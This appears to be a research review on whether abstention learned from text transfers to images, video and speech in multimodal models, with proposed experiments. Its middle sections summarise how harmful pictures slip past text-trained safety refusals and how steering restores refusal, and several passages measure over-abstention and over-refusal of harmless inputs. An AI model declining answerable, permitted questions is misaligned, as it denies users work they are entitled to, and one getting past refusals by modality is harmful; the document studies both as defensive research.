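Four searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a model to abstain using only text and then tests it on images or recordings. None of the searches was specific to audio, so they could have missed a study of sound alone. The closest experiment they found trains a model to give calibrated probabilities, which could support abstention but are not themselves abstention.

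### CLUE: probabilities learned from text

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran that experiment in *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026). The paper introduces CLUE, a method that trains an omni-modal model to estimate the probability that a claim is true given only a piece of evidence. The evidence is a sentence, an audio clip or a video, and a claim might be that a cathedral's spire has fallen.

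For text, the training labels came from UNLI, a dataset of probabilities that people had assigned to such claims. For sound and video, larger models judged each claim five times, and the average became the label. The trained model doesn't write its estimate as a number. It spreads its prediction over 100 new tokens, each standing for one value $b_i$ between 0 and 1. Training moves this distribution $P$ towards a narrow bell curve $Q$ centred on the label, by minimizing

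$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

The estimate is then the weighted average $\hat p = \sum_i b_i P_i$.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, once on all the data and once on each type of data alone. The text-only version used UNLI, the audio-only version used Clotho, a collection of captioned sound clips, and the video-only version used WikiVideo, which pairs claims about news events with footage. The tests used separate UNLI examples and 2,526 human-rated claims covering ten WikiVideo events that were not in the training data. The raters noted whether the picture or the sound alone was enough to judge each claim, so the two could be tested separately. The table gives the mean squared error times 100, so lower is better. Its last row shows a larger model from the same family without this training.

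| Training | Text | Picture only | Sound only | Picture and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (UNLI) | 5.0 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Audio only (Clotho) | 8.1 | 22.4 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| Video only (WikiVideo) | 10.5 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| All three | 5.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| None, 7B model | 11.4 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

Text-only training gives the best result on text but poor results elsewhere. The text-only model's errors on images and sound are more than twice those of the model trained on everything. The results in the table suggest a failure to transfer but can't establish it.

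It is hard to judge how bad an error of 16 or 22 is. Most human ratings lie near 0 or 1, and if every label were exactly 0 or 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would score 25. On sound, the text-only model is barely better than that. A better constant would score even lower. If a share $p$ of the claims were true, always answering $p$ would give an error of $p(1-p)$, which is 16 on this scale for $p = 0.8$. The text-only model could therefore have scored 16.2 on pictures without using them. The researchers checked the fully trained model for this by removing the evidence and leaving only the claim, and its accuracy on yes-or-no judgements about pictures fell from 74.6 to 46.5 percent. They report no such check for the text-only model.

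A bigger problem is that each kind of input has its own dataset. The model trained only on audio does worst on sound, with an error of 37.0, well above the error from always predicting 0.5. If the kind of input were what mattered, it should have done best. Clotho's captioned clips probably have little in common with the soundtracks of news footage. The video-only model does better on sound, at 16.3, perhaps because its training data came from the same collection as the test. The text-only model may therefore have done badly because it had never trained on pictures and sound, or because it had never trained on claims about news.

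There is also no result for the 3-billion-parameter model before training. The text-only model has higher errors on pictures and sound than the untrained 7-billion-parameter one, but the larger model may have been better from the start, and it wrote its estimates as ordinary numbers. Text training helped a lot if the untrained small model had an error of 30 on sound, but did harm if that error was 15.

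Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model abstains correctly, because the task requires a low probability both when the evidence contradicts a claim and when it doesn't address it. A model might give 0.05 to the claim that the spire fell because the evidence shows the spire standing or because it doesn't show the cathedral at all. The model should answer "I don't know" only in the second case.

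### Pinocchio: from pictures to text

A high squared error can also hide useful transfer. A model may rank claims well while all its probabilities are too high, and a few labelled examples can correct that. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLM, *Pinocchio*, to judge other models' answers. It reads a question, a model's answer and any picture, and outputs the probability that the answer is right. On subject areas left out of training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 27.1 percent. ECE groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Adjusting the probabilities with about 100 labelled answers reduced the ECE to 5.0 percent, but did not restore the ranking ability that the judge had lost on those subjects. CLUE's results would be more informative about transfer if they included AUROC, which measures ranking alone.

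Hayes and colleagues also found transfer from pictures to text. They trained judges on small numbers of text examples, with and without the full set of picture examples, and tested them on new text answers. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Text examples | Text alone | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | 73.0 | 78.9 |
| 2,500 | 79.1 | 81.5 |

Learning to spot wrong answers about pictures therefore helped the judge spot wrong answers to text questions, but each picture example helped much less than a text example. With 1,000 text examples, adding the picture set did about as much as adding 1,500 more text examples, and the main training mixture contains 17,778 picture examples. Some of the gain may also come from more practice at judging answers in general, because the comparison didn't hold the total number of examples fixed.

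Hayes and colleagues did not test the opposite direction, from text to pictures, which is the one that matters here. Their text-only judge, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 86.1 percent, but they scored it only on text answers. When they withheld five benchmarks at a time from the main judge's training data, the remaining data always included both text and pictures.

Transfer may be easier from pictures to text than from text to pictures, because every example with a picture also contains a written question and answer. It therefore trains the backbone on text as well, whereas a text example never trains it on picture vectors. CLUE's results fit this loosely. Audio-only and video-only training gave lower errors on text than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, while text-only training gave higher errors on pictures and sound.

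### What changes when the picture is missing

Transfer from text also depends on how similarly the backbone handles text and images with the same content. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 4,500 questions about images. With the original image, the model's accuracy was 88.3 percent and its ECE was 8.8 percent. When a detailed written description replaced the image, accuracy fell to 72.3 percent and ECE rose to 25.4 percent, because the model stayed confident while making more mistakes.

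A description leaves things out, which could explain the whole drop. To test this, the team had an image generator draw a new picture from the description and gave the model that picture instead. Accuracy recovered to 84.4 percent, and the ECE fell to 14.9 percent. The generator may have added typical details that happened to be right, but it had no other information about the original picture. The form of the input therefore seems to affect LLaVA's confidence even when the information is much the same.

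The team also compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model it is built on, on multiple-choice exam questions without pictures. Vicuna answered 53.9 percent correctly with an ECE of 20.1 percent, while LLaVA answered 39.8 percent correctly with an ECE of 42.0 percent. Training on pictures had made the backbone less accurate and more overconfident on plain text. If developers teach a language model to abstain and attach an image encoder afterwards, the later training might therefore undo the earlier training. LLaVA-1.5 is a small model from 2023, and newer ones may lose less accuracy and become less overconfident, but Kim and colleagues found the same overconfidence in a Qwen-based VLM.

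The more recent *Transcribe, Then Reason* (Li and Shi, 2026) found no such penalty, but it used images of text instead of natural pictures. It presented the same invented facts as plain text and as an image of that text. Leading commercial models retrieved the facts equally well from both, with up to 48 facts on a page. Blurring the page lowered the scores, so the test could have detected a difference. With speech, an apparent gap disappeared when a natural-sounding voice replaced a robotic one. When the task required combining several facts, Claude did better with the image than with the text.

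Both results can be true, because reading a clear page is close to receiving the text itself, while a photograph requires the model to work out what is there. Li and Shi measured only whether models could find and combine facts that were present, and noticing that a fact is absent may be harder. If a current model has learned to abstain when a typed notice lacks the answer, their results suggest it has a fair chance of doing the same with a scan of the notice. Their results don't support the same conclusion about a photograph of a street.

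### From faulty questions to faulty videos

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a signal learned from wording also works for visual evidence. It contains 1,404 generated pairs of physics problems, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In half of the pairs, the unanswerable version changes the video so that a wall hides the outcome or the clip ends too early, for example before the dice have settled. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question changes to one it can't answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear or a detail that the video can't show.

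The 16 VLMs tested typically abstained about four times as often on faulty questions as on faulty videos. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 55 percent of the questions with a false premise and on 6.5 percent of the clips that ended early. But these two cases also differ in the kind of fault, because a false premise is often visible in the wording alone. In the scenes with a wall, where the faulty questions ask about details that can't be seen, the rates were much closer, at 17 percent for questions and 11 percent for videos. The fourfold difference therefore overstates how much harder it is for the models to abstain on visual faults than on textual ones.

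The researchers then trained probes on the activations of three open models. In the tests most relevant here, they trained each probe to distinguish faulty questions from sound ones, then tested whether it could distinguish faulty videos from intact ones. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Clips that end early | 81.3 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
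| False premises | Hidden outcomes | 86.0 | 67.4 | 80.1 |
| Unobservable details | Hidden outcomes | 83.8 | 65.7 | 82.0 |
| Unobservable details | Clips that end early | 64.5 | 86.3 | 60.3 |

Every video in these probes' training data was intact, so the probes can't have learned what a hidden outcome or a shortened clip looks like. The results therefore suggest that the models represent some faulty questions and some faulty videos in similar ways. The similarity is probably weaker than the results imply, because each figure comes from the layer that did best on the test data. Intact and faulty videos differ in consistent ways, so even an unrelated direction could separate them fairly well in one of Qwen's 37 layers, for example.

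Steering avoids part of this problem because it tests whether the signal affects the reply. Pramono and colleagues took a direction from questions about unobservable details and added it to Qwen's activations while the model processed intact videos of unpredictable scenes. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", the model abstained on all of them. A direction taken from videos with hidden outcomes produced abstention on 90 percent. A signal found through wording can therefore control abstention about a video. But all these videos were answerable, so every abstention caused by steering was a mistake, and the test doesn't show that the signal makes a model more selective. The effect also depended on the prompt. Averaged over eight combinations of source and target, steering raised Qwen's abstention on answerable videos from 11 to 54 percent with the permissive prompt, but only from 0 to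 1 percent without it.

This is the best evidence so far that text-only abstention training could affect behaviour on video. It is indirect, because the researchers did not train the models to abstain and every prompt included a video.

### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would present the same content in several forms. Suppose a bus notice states that the last bus leaves at 23:40, and a second version omits that line. The question, "When does the last bus leave?", is answerable from the first version only. A research team could present both versions in four ways:

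- as typed text
- as an image of the typed text
- as a clear spoken recording
- as a photograph of a timetable at a bus stop, with a sticker over the last row in the unanswerable version

Replacing typed text with an image of that text changes very little except how the content reaches the backbone. With a photograph, the model also has to notice that something is missing from the scene, which adds difficulty. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) compares the confidence that VLMs state for text and image inputs, so it covers calibration but not abstention.

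A second set of items should test knowledge gaps. For instance, the team could ask when a church was built, identifying the church by its written name, its spoken name or a photograph. They would have to check which questions the model can answer in each form, because it may answer correctly when given the church's name but fail when shown a photograph.

The team would then train three versions of one model. It would need to use the same number of examples and training steps for each, and change only the backbone.

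| Version | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Control | Typed text, answerable questions only |
| Text-only | Typed text, answerable and unanswerable questions |
| Matched | The same items as the text-only version, in the form of the test |

The occlusion and perspective adapters in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* are hard to compare because their training times and learning rates differed.

For each form, let $J$ be abstention recall minus the over-abstention rate. The share of the possible improvement that text-only training achieves is

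$$T = \frac{J_{\text{text-only}} - J_{\text{control}}}{J_{\text{matched}} - J_{\text{control}}}$$

Suppose the control version has a recall of 15 percent on photographs and over-abstains on 3 percent, so $J$ is 12 points. The text-only version has a recall of 60 percent and over-abstains on 15 percent ($J = 45$), and the matched version has a recall of 80 percent and over-abstains on 14 percent ($J = 66$). Then $T = (45 - 12)/(66 - 12) = 33/54$, or about 0.61, so training on text alone produced about three fifths of the gain from training on photographs. The ratio is only useful if matched training clearly raises $J$, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

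The experiment needs answerable items too, because a model that learns to abstain may also decline questions it could have answered. When Hasanov and colleagues instructed LLaVA-1.6 to say "unanswerable" where appropriate, it abstained on 94 percent of one benchmark's unanswerable questions, up from 33 percent, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 37.5 to 6.1 percent. The team should also record why the model declines and whether it then answers anyway, using the labels that Suresh and colleagues developed for this.

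Several checks would guard against other explanations. Asking the questions without the notice would expose cues in their wording. Asking the model to transcribe each notice would show whether it had read or heard the content, which is worth checking because models don't always use what they perceive. When Li and Shi had a model review long recordings and papers, 99.7 percent of the facts missing from its reviews appeared in its transcripts. The team should also repeat each training run, since over-abstention varied widely between runs in the support-completion experiments. With 1,000 unanswerable items per form, the margin of error on a difference in recall between two versions would be at most about 4.4 points, before counting this variation between runs.

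To separate detection from the decision to abstain, the team should train a probe and choose its layer using only typed text, then apply it unchanged to the other forms, before and after the model's abstention training.

The results would distinguish the three views of abstention. If it is one general skill, $T$ should be high in every form, including photographs. If each source of uncertainty needs its own training, $T$ might be high for images of text and for speech but low for photographs, where the missing evidence looks different. If models already detect missing evidence but fail to act on it, $T$ should be highest wherever the text probe worked before training, and training should hardly change the probe's AUROC. If $T$ is near zero even for an image of the typed notice, the model has learned a habit tied to typed input.

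The model's training data should be public, so that the team can check whether they include unanswerable questions about pictures. Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. CLUE's training ran on four A100 graphics processors, a common type in research, and each adapter in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* needed two. Producing a thousand matched pairs of natural photographs would probably take more work than the training.

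## What the transfer of safety refusals shows

Researchers have studied the transfer of safety refusals from text to images far more than the transfer of abstention. Developers usually use written examples to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and attach an image encoder later, so they need to know whether the finished model also refuses when the harm is in an image. The same language model produces both refusals and abstentions, often in similar words. If refusal learned in text transfers to images, that is some reason to expect abstention to transfer too.

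### Harmful captions and harmful pictures

In an early study, *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that safety refusals learned in text largely failed to transfer to images. They collected 20,531 images in seven categories, including pornography, guns and cigarettes, and had a VLM write a caption for each. They then gave three VLMs either the image or its caption, asked for a description of the harmful content, and measured how often the model avoided a harmful reply. In the pornography category, Qwen-VL-Chat did so for 70.64 percent of the captions and 4.23 percent of the images. Its underlying language model had scored 72.96 percent on the captions before any training on images, so the image training had barely weakened refusal in text. Across all models and categories, the VLMs' rates ranged from 7 to 89 percent for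 captions and stayed below 6 percent for images.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model has to notice the harmful thing in a picture but can read its name in a caption. Some of the categories are also debatable, since a model that describes a photo of a glass of beer hasn't obviously failed.

To find the cause, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers that trigger a refusal. They converted each layer's activations into probabilities for the next word and found the first layer at which an apologetic word such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. Hiding the harmful words from the model at those layers reduced refusals more than hiding them elsewhere. At the same layers, a picture and its caption had rather dissimilar activations. Xu and colleagues concluded that the picture's meaning doesn't reach these layers in a form they can use. When they added the caption's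 average activation to the picture's, the model refused pictures more often, especially when they did this at the layers they had identified. This result fits their conclusion, but adding the caption's activation also gives the model the caption's content. The experiment therefore shows that the layers would respond to the right input, but it doesn't explain why pictures fail to supply it.

Their remedy, text-guided alignment, changes how a VLM learns to use pictures. For each training image, the researchers obtained a caption and a related text from a large collection. With $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ for the average activations of the image, the caption and the related text at layer $j$, they added this term to the usual loss:

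$$\sum_j \Big[-\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\big(1 + e^{\cos(R_j, C_j) - \cos(I_j, C_j)}\big)\Big]$$

The first part pulls the image's activation towards the caption's. The second penalizes the model when the related text is closer to the caption than the image is. None of the training examples taught the model to refuse a harmful picture, although the text collection included 5,000 harmful passages. The resulting model resisted 9 to 31 percent of the harmful pictures, depending on the category, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary VLM with the same backbone. Its rates were 53 to 77 percent of those at which the backbone alone resisted the captions. Better alignment therefore recovered much of the text behaviour, but the backbone's own rates were low.

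### What later work found

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found that adding a picture to a request shifted a model's activations in the direction associated with safe requests, whatever the picture showed. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B the same requests with either a picture or a caption. A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests in text was about 90 percent accurate on text, but about 60 percent accurate when pictures replaced the captions. It labelled roughly 95 percent of the harmless picture requests as safe, but also roughly 70 percent of the harmful ones. Removing the part of the shift that affected apparent safety made the models refuse more harmful requests, without retraining.

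A shift of that kind is promising for transfer because a simple correction can undo it. However, even a probe trained on picture requests reached only about 65 percent. These two models hardly separated harmful pictures from harmless ones in a way that a linear probe could detect, and text training would probably do little to change that.

Both models are old, but Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that scale won't remove the problem, because pictures and text carry different information. They tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" in separate text and image encoders. Every text encoder ranked the right concept in its top ten more than 75 percent of the time, while every image encoder did so less than 45 percent of the time. If the relations between concepts differ between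 text and image representations, no linear map can match all the concepts in one to those in the other, though a map could still match one property, such as harmfulness.

### MARS

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found such a match in newer models. Their method, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), needs no retraining and no harmful pictures. They gave each VLM 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests, and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it accepted. They then subtracted the average activation for the accepted requests from the average for the refused ones, and scaled the difference to length one to get a refusal direction $\hat d$.

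In their first attempt, they amplified the component of each picture's activation along $\hat d$. At most layers, the models then refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, so a direction found in text worked on pictures. But the models also refused many harmless pictures, including 96.4 percent of them at one layer of Gemma 3.

The trouble was that pictures tended to push activations towards refusal regardless of what they showed. To estimate this push, the researchers gave the model 128 plain images in random colours and averaged the activations. Subtracting that average, $\mu$, re-centres an activation $h$, so that its position along $\hat d$ reflects the picture's content more than the mere presence of a picture. Their steering rule then amounts to

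$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat d & \text{if } (h - \mu)\cdot \hat d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Activations on the harmless side stay unchanged. The strength $r$ is the distance from the re-centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text and one for accepted text. This keeps the step from moving the activation far outside the range the model normally produces. The researchers chose the layer by scoring each one on text alone. They favoured layers where the refusal direction stayed similar on a second set of requests, where harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart, and where harmless requests lay well clear of the boundary.

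The table shows the percentage of pictures each model refused to describe. Without steering, no model refused more than 0.5 percent of the harmless pictures.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: MARS | Harmful: MARS without re-centring | Harmless: MARS | Harmless: MARS without re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
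| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

Molmo2 refused almost everything until the researchers re-centred its activations. Re-centring was less clearly an improvement for the two Qwen models. It made Qwen3-VL refuse fewer harmless pictures, but the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless pictures shrank from 83 to 76 percentage points. Layer choice also mattered. When the researchers steered every layer, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused fewer than 1 percent of the harmful pictures.

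The same text direction also raised refusal rates on a benchmark of harmful videos with innocent-sounding requests, from 28.8 to 88.2 percent for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent for InternVL. Every item called for a refusal, so the benchmark can't measure over-refusal.

A model could rarely refuse harmless pictures and still become less useful. Under MARS, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6 percent of them, but its accuracy on a set of exam questions with pictures fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. The other four models lost no accuracy on the same questions. D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am unable to". This method would also count "I cannot tell what this shows" as a refusal, so some of the measured effect could be abstention.

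### Training in one modality and testing in another

MARS steers a model at run time, whereas a transfer experiment in the strict sense changes the training. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *OMNIGUARD*. OmniGuard is a guard model, which judges whether content is harmful and leaves the reply to another system. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter omni-modal model on three of the four modalities (text, images, video and audio) and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each. The F1 score for detecting harmful content in images was 76.8 when training excluded images and 78.3 when it included them. The corresponding scores were 84.7 and 88.1 for text, 76.6 and 78.9 for video, and 65.1 and 64.6 for audio.

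Leaving out a modality therefore lowered performance very little. But no version was trained on text alone, and the remaining modalities often resembled the missing one. The version without images, for example, was still trained on video. One of the two audio tests used written prompts read aloud by a speech program, and scores on it fell when the training left out text. The results show that a model can learn to detect harm in a modality it wasn't trained on, but not how much of that it could have learned from text.

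In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three older VLMs on text alone. They used 1,500 harmful written requests to make harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, changing only adapters in the backbone. Harmful replies to requests presented as pictures then fell below 5 percent in all three models. The transfer appears to have succeeded, and a test of abstention would need the same design.

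The pictures contained written requests, though, so the models only had to read them. Changing how the writing looked also undid much of the effect. After the text training, the researchers checked the models' usefulness only on questions given as text, so a model that had learned to refuse every picture would have passed all their tests.

### Forgetting that stays in text

UNLINK-VL, a benchmark of forgetting, comes closer to abstention because some of its training replies are "I don't know". In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two families of VLMs could recognize both by name and in a picture, then tried to make the models forget facts about them. One of their four methods fine-tunes the model to answer questions about these subjects with "I don't know" or a similar phrase. One version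 of this method used training questions that named the subject, and another used questions that showed a picture of it. The test pictures were different from the training pictures.

The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percent after training that could change all its weights. "Other facts" cover subjects the model was supposed to keep answering questions about.

| Training | Named: target facts | Named: other facts | Pictured: target facts | Pictured: other facts |
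|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| "I don't know", named subjects | 52.9 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| "I don't know", pictured subjects | 64.3 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 69.9 |

Text-only training lowered accuracy on the target facts by 32 points when the question named the subject and by 10 points when it showed a picture. The 10-point drop overstates the transfer, because accuracy on other facts about pictured subjects fell almost as much, by 9 points. Training on pictures did carry over to questions that named the subject, lowering accuracy by 21 points on the target facts and 10 points on the others. Training with adapters, a lighter method, gave a similar pattern, as did a 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

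Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, which falls whether a model abstains or gives a wrong answer. After text-only training with adapters, the model was asked where Taylor Swift was born. It said it was not sure when the question named her, but answered "Canada" when shown her picture. She was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania.

The training also differs from R-Tuning. These models knew the facts and were learning to say "I don't know" about a list of subjects, rather than to check their own knowledge. A name in the question is an easy cue for that response. When a picture replaces the name, the cue is missing until the backbone has identified who or what the picture shows, which Cohen and colleagues found can happen late in the network. The result is a warning about abstention tied to particular facts, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to notice when it fails to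 retrieve a fact.

### A shared decision to decline

A model may use much of the same internal mechanism to decline harmful requests and unanswerable questions, even though they call for different judgements. Son and colleagues tested this with 213 sets of four written prompts, each set on a single topic. Each set contained one prompt about something fictional or unverifiable, one harmful prompt, and two close variants that deserved an ordinary answer. For each kind of declining, they computed the average change in activations between the answerable variant and the prompt that the model declined. In six models, the directions of these two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The two kinds differed mainly in later layers, and Son and colleagues suggest that a model commits to declining before it determines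 the reason.

Steering results support the idea that abstention and refusal partly overlap. When Lim and colleagues subtracted their abstention direction, which they had found using only harmless questions, models also refused fewer harmful requests. But adding each direction separately produced different replies to the same harmless question. On the Cleopatra question, Llama denied any record of such a person under abstention steering, but said "I can't provide information on that" under refusal steering.

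If safety refusal and abstention largely share the commitment to decline, the MARS results are relevant to abstention. They show that a direction found in text can make a model decline when the input is a picture or a video. In TRAPSBench's steering experiments, a direction from faulty questions made a model abstain on videos, which suggests the same is true of abstention itself.

Instructions to abstain can have similar side effects. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three VLMs to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible. They call this a safety constraint, but it is abstention in the sense used here. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 32 percent of a sample of ordinary photo questions, none of which it had declined before. It was still using the picture, since corrupting the photo changed its preference for the first word of its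 reply. Suppressing a direction associated with declining brought answers back. Some of the abstentions may have been justified, because the sample was not limited to questions the model had originally answered correctly. Still, the model's readiness to decline changed a great deal while the picture stayed the same, as it did in MARS before re-centring.

### Harm survives translation, but ignorance may not

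The overlap concerns the decision. The analogy is much weaker for detection, because harmfulness belongs to the content and a knowledge gap belongs to the model. Let $x$ be a written request and $m(x)$ the same request with a picture in place of some of the words. If the translation is faithful, a harmful request stays harmful:

$$\text{harmful}(m(x)) = \text{harmful}(x)$$

A knowledge gap also depends on the model's weights $\theta$, and nothing guarantees the corresponding equation:

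$$\text{gap}_\theta(m(x)) \neq \text{gap}_\theta(x) \quad \text{for some } x$$

If a model can give a church's date from its name but not from a photo, an abstention rule that transferred perfectly from text would wrongly lead it to answer when shown the photo. Developers do want refusals of harmful content to transfer perfectly.

Poor perception also lowers a model's refusal rate, even though it is a reason to abstain. A model that can't make out a weapon in a dark photo, for example, has nothing to refuse. The low refusal rates for pictures in Xu and colleagues' experiment may come partly from models that missed what was there, and to that extent they don't predict that abstention would fail. Good results with MARS don't predict that abstention would succeed either, because MARS works when the backbone has recognized something harmful, while abstention often requires the backbone to register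 that something is absent.

A supporter of the analogy can answer that this contrast is too sharp. Evidence gaps and false premises depend on the input, much as harm does, and a leaflet without departure times still lacks them when scanned. Whether a picture is harmful can also depend on the request, since a photo of a kitchen knife is harmless with most requests and harmful with a few. The safety results are therefore a fair guide to evidence gaps that remain when the input changes from text to a picture, especially one that is mostly text. The UNLINK-VL results are more relevant to gaps in the model's knowledge, which the safety results predict poorly, and they are more discouraging.

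The experiments make it fairly likely that text training could make a VLM more willing to abstain on pictures, but they give much less reason to expect that it would abstain on the right ones. A simple correction based on MARS might be to subtract whatever pictures in general add to the abstention signal. However, the plain coloured images used in MARS would be a bad choice for estimating that amount. They are neutral with respect to harm, but they contain almost none of the evidence needed to answer most questions about a scene. Subtracting their activation could therefore remove the signal that should make the model abstain. Ordinary photographs paired with questions the model can answer would be a safer reference, but collecting them means the method would no longer rely on text alone.

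## Whether audio models know when they cannot answer

Learning to abstain in text is more likely to help a model with spoken questions than with questions about sounds. When someone asks a voice assistant who was mayor of their village in 1931, the sound only delivers the words, so a model that has learned to abstain on the typed question might well abstain on the spoken one. But to say which bird is singing, a model has to work from the recording, and the wording of the question doesn't show when the recording is too poor to identify the bird.

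### Spoken questions

In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a language model's behaviour stays the same when questions are spoken instead of written. They connected four text models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families to the encoder of Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, through a two-layer projector that shortens the encoder's output fivefold. They then trained each model on 637,283 short dialogues with computer-generated speech, updating either all the text model's weights or only a small adapter, and tested it on the same questions in spoken and written form. The table gives percentages for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

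| Training | Steps | Harmful requests refused: spoken / written | Factual questions right: spoken / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,000 | 77.50 / 96.73 | 31.83 / 44.44 |
| All weights | 10,000 | 98.46 / 99.04 | 33.45 / 40.60 |
| Adapter | 2,000 | 32.17 / 88.08 | 23.33 / 39.96 |
| Adapter | 10,000 | 84.42 / 88.08 | 30.38 / 40.14 |

The refusals in the table are safety refusals, so they don't measure abstention. They do show that a model can refuse spoken requests almost as often as written ones. The model probably learned most of this behaviour from text, because the researchers had filtered the spoken dialogues for safety.

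Factual knowledge carried over less well. After 10,000 steps, the fully trained model's accuracy was still 7 points lower on spoken questions than on written ones, and the gap had narrowed partly because its written score fell. A model may need only the gist of a harmful request to refuse it, while the answer to a factual question can depend on one name. When someone asked aloud what people speak in Brittany, a model answered about Britain. In another case, a model understood a spoken question about the biggest wasp but named the tarantula hawk. It gave the right answer, the Asian giant hornet, when it read the question. R-Tuning on typed questions would label both facts "sure", and those labels would be wrong for the spoken versions, as they can be for pictures.

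One possible remedy is to make speech look more like text inside the backbone, though similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour. In *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how similar speech and text representations were on entering the backbone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2-Audio, an open audio model, scored 0.41. A model trained with their method scored 0.64 and did well on benchmarks. A variant of the method reached 0.71 but did worse on all four benchmarks they compared.

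Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found a similar mismatch deeper in the network. In Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken and written versions of a question had similar activations in the middle layers, but the late layers separated right answers from wrong ones differently. The researchers measured this separation by a margin,

$$m = q_{\text{correct}} - \max_{c \neq \text{correct}} q_c$$

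where $q_c$ is the probability that a layer's activations give to candidate answer $c$. On 233 reasoning questions that the model got right only in writing, the written margin in the last six layers was larger by 0.135 on average. On 107 that it got right only in speech, the spoken margin was larger by 0.230. Hsu and colleagues sorted the questions by outcome, so these figures locate the difference without explaining it. The effect on accuracy varied by task. Accuracy on navigation puzzles was 58 percent either way, but on puzzles about who is lying it fell from 89.6 percent in writing to 52 percent in speech.

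If a model's late layers also determine whether it abstains, the model could represent a spoken question much like the typed version and still answer only one of them. Hsu and colleagues did not test this.

### Spoken passages that lack the answer

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention with typed questions about passages that a person or a computer read aloud. One system, Qwen2-Audio, received the recordings directly. In the other, Whisper transcribed them and a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered from the transcript. The table gives recall and over-abstention, in percent, when the prompt told the systems to say so when the recording lacked the answer.

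| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Transcribe, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech, mostly generated questions | 82.5 / 61.7 | 97.5 / 6.7 |
| Human speech, questions by crowdworkers | 30.2 / 0.7 | 32.3 / 11.3 |

The gap between text and audio models in the first row disappears in the second. The first row alone suggests that text models can abstain well and that this skill has not transferred to audio models. Crowdworkers wrote the second test's unanswerable questions to look answerable, so that test was harder in two ways.

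To separate the two changes, the researchers asked both systems the same 214 questions twice, once with a synthetic recording of each passage and once with a human one. The transcribing system answered 11.1 percent of the unanswerable questions after synthetic speech and 65.9 percent after human speech. Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6 and 72.2 percent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The change of questions affected it more. It had answered only 17.5 percent of the generated questions after synthetic speech, though the passages differed too.

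Nesterenko and colleagues blame transcription errors, such as "Ontario" for "Monterey". Such errors easily explain wrong answers, but it is less clear why they would make a text model stop abstaining. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B received only text in both conditions. If its abstention depends on a clean transcript, abstention can fail even when the input is still text.

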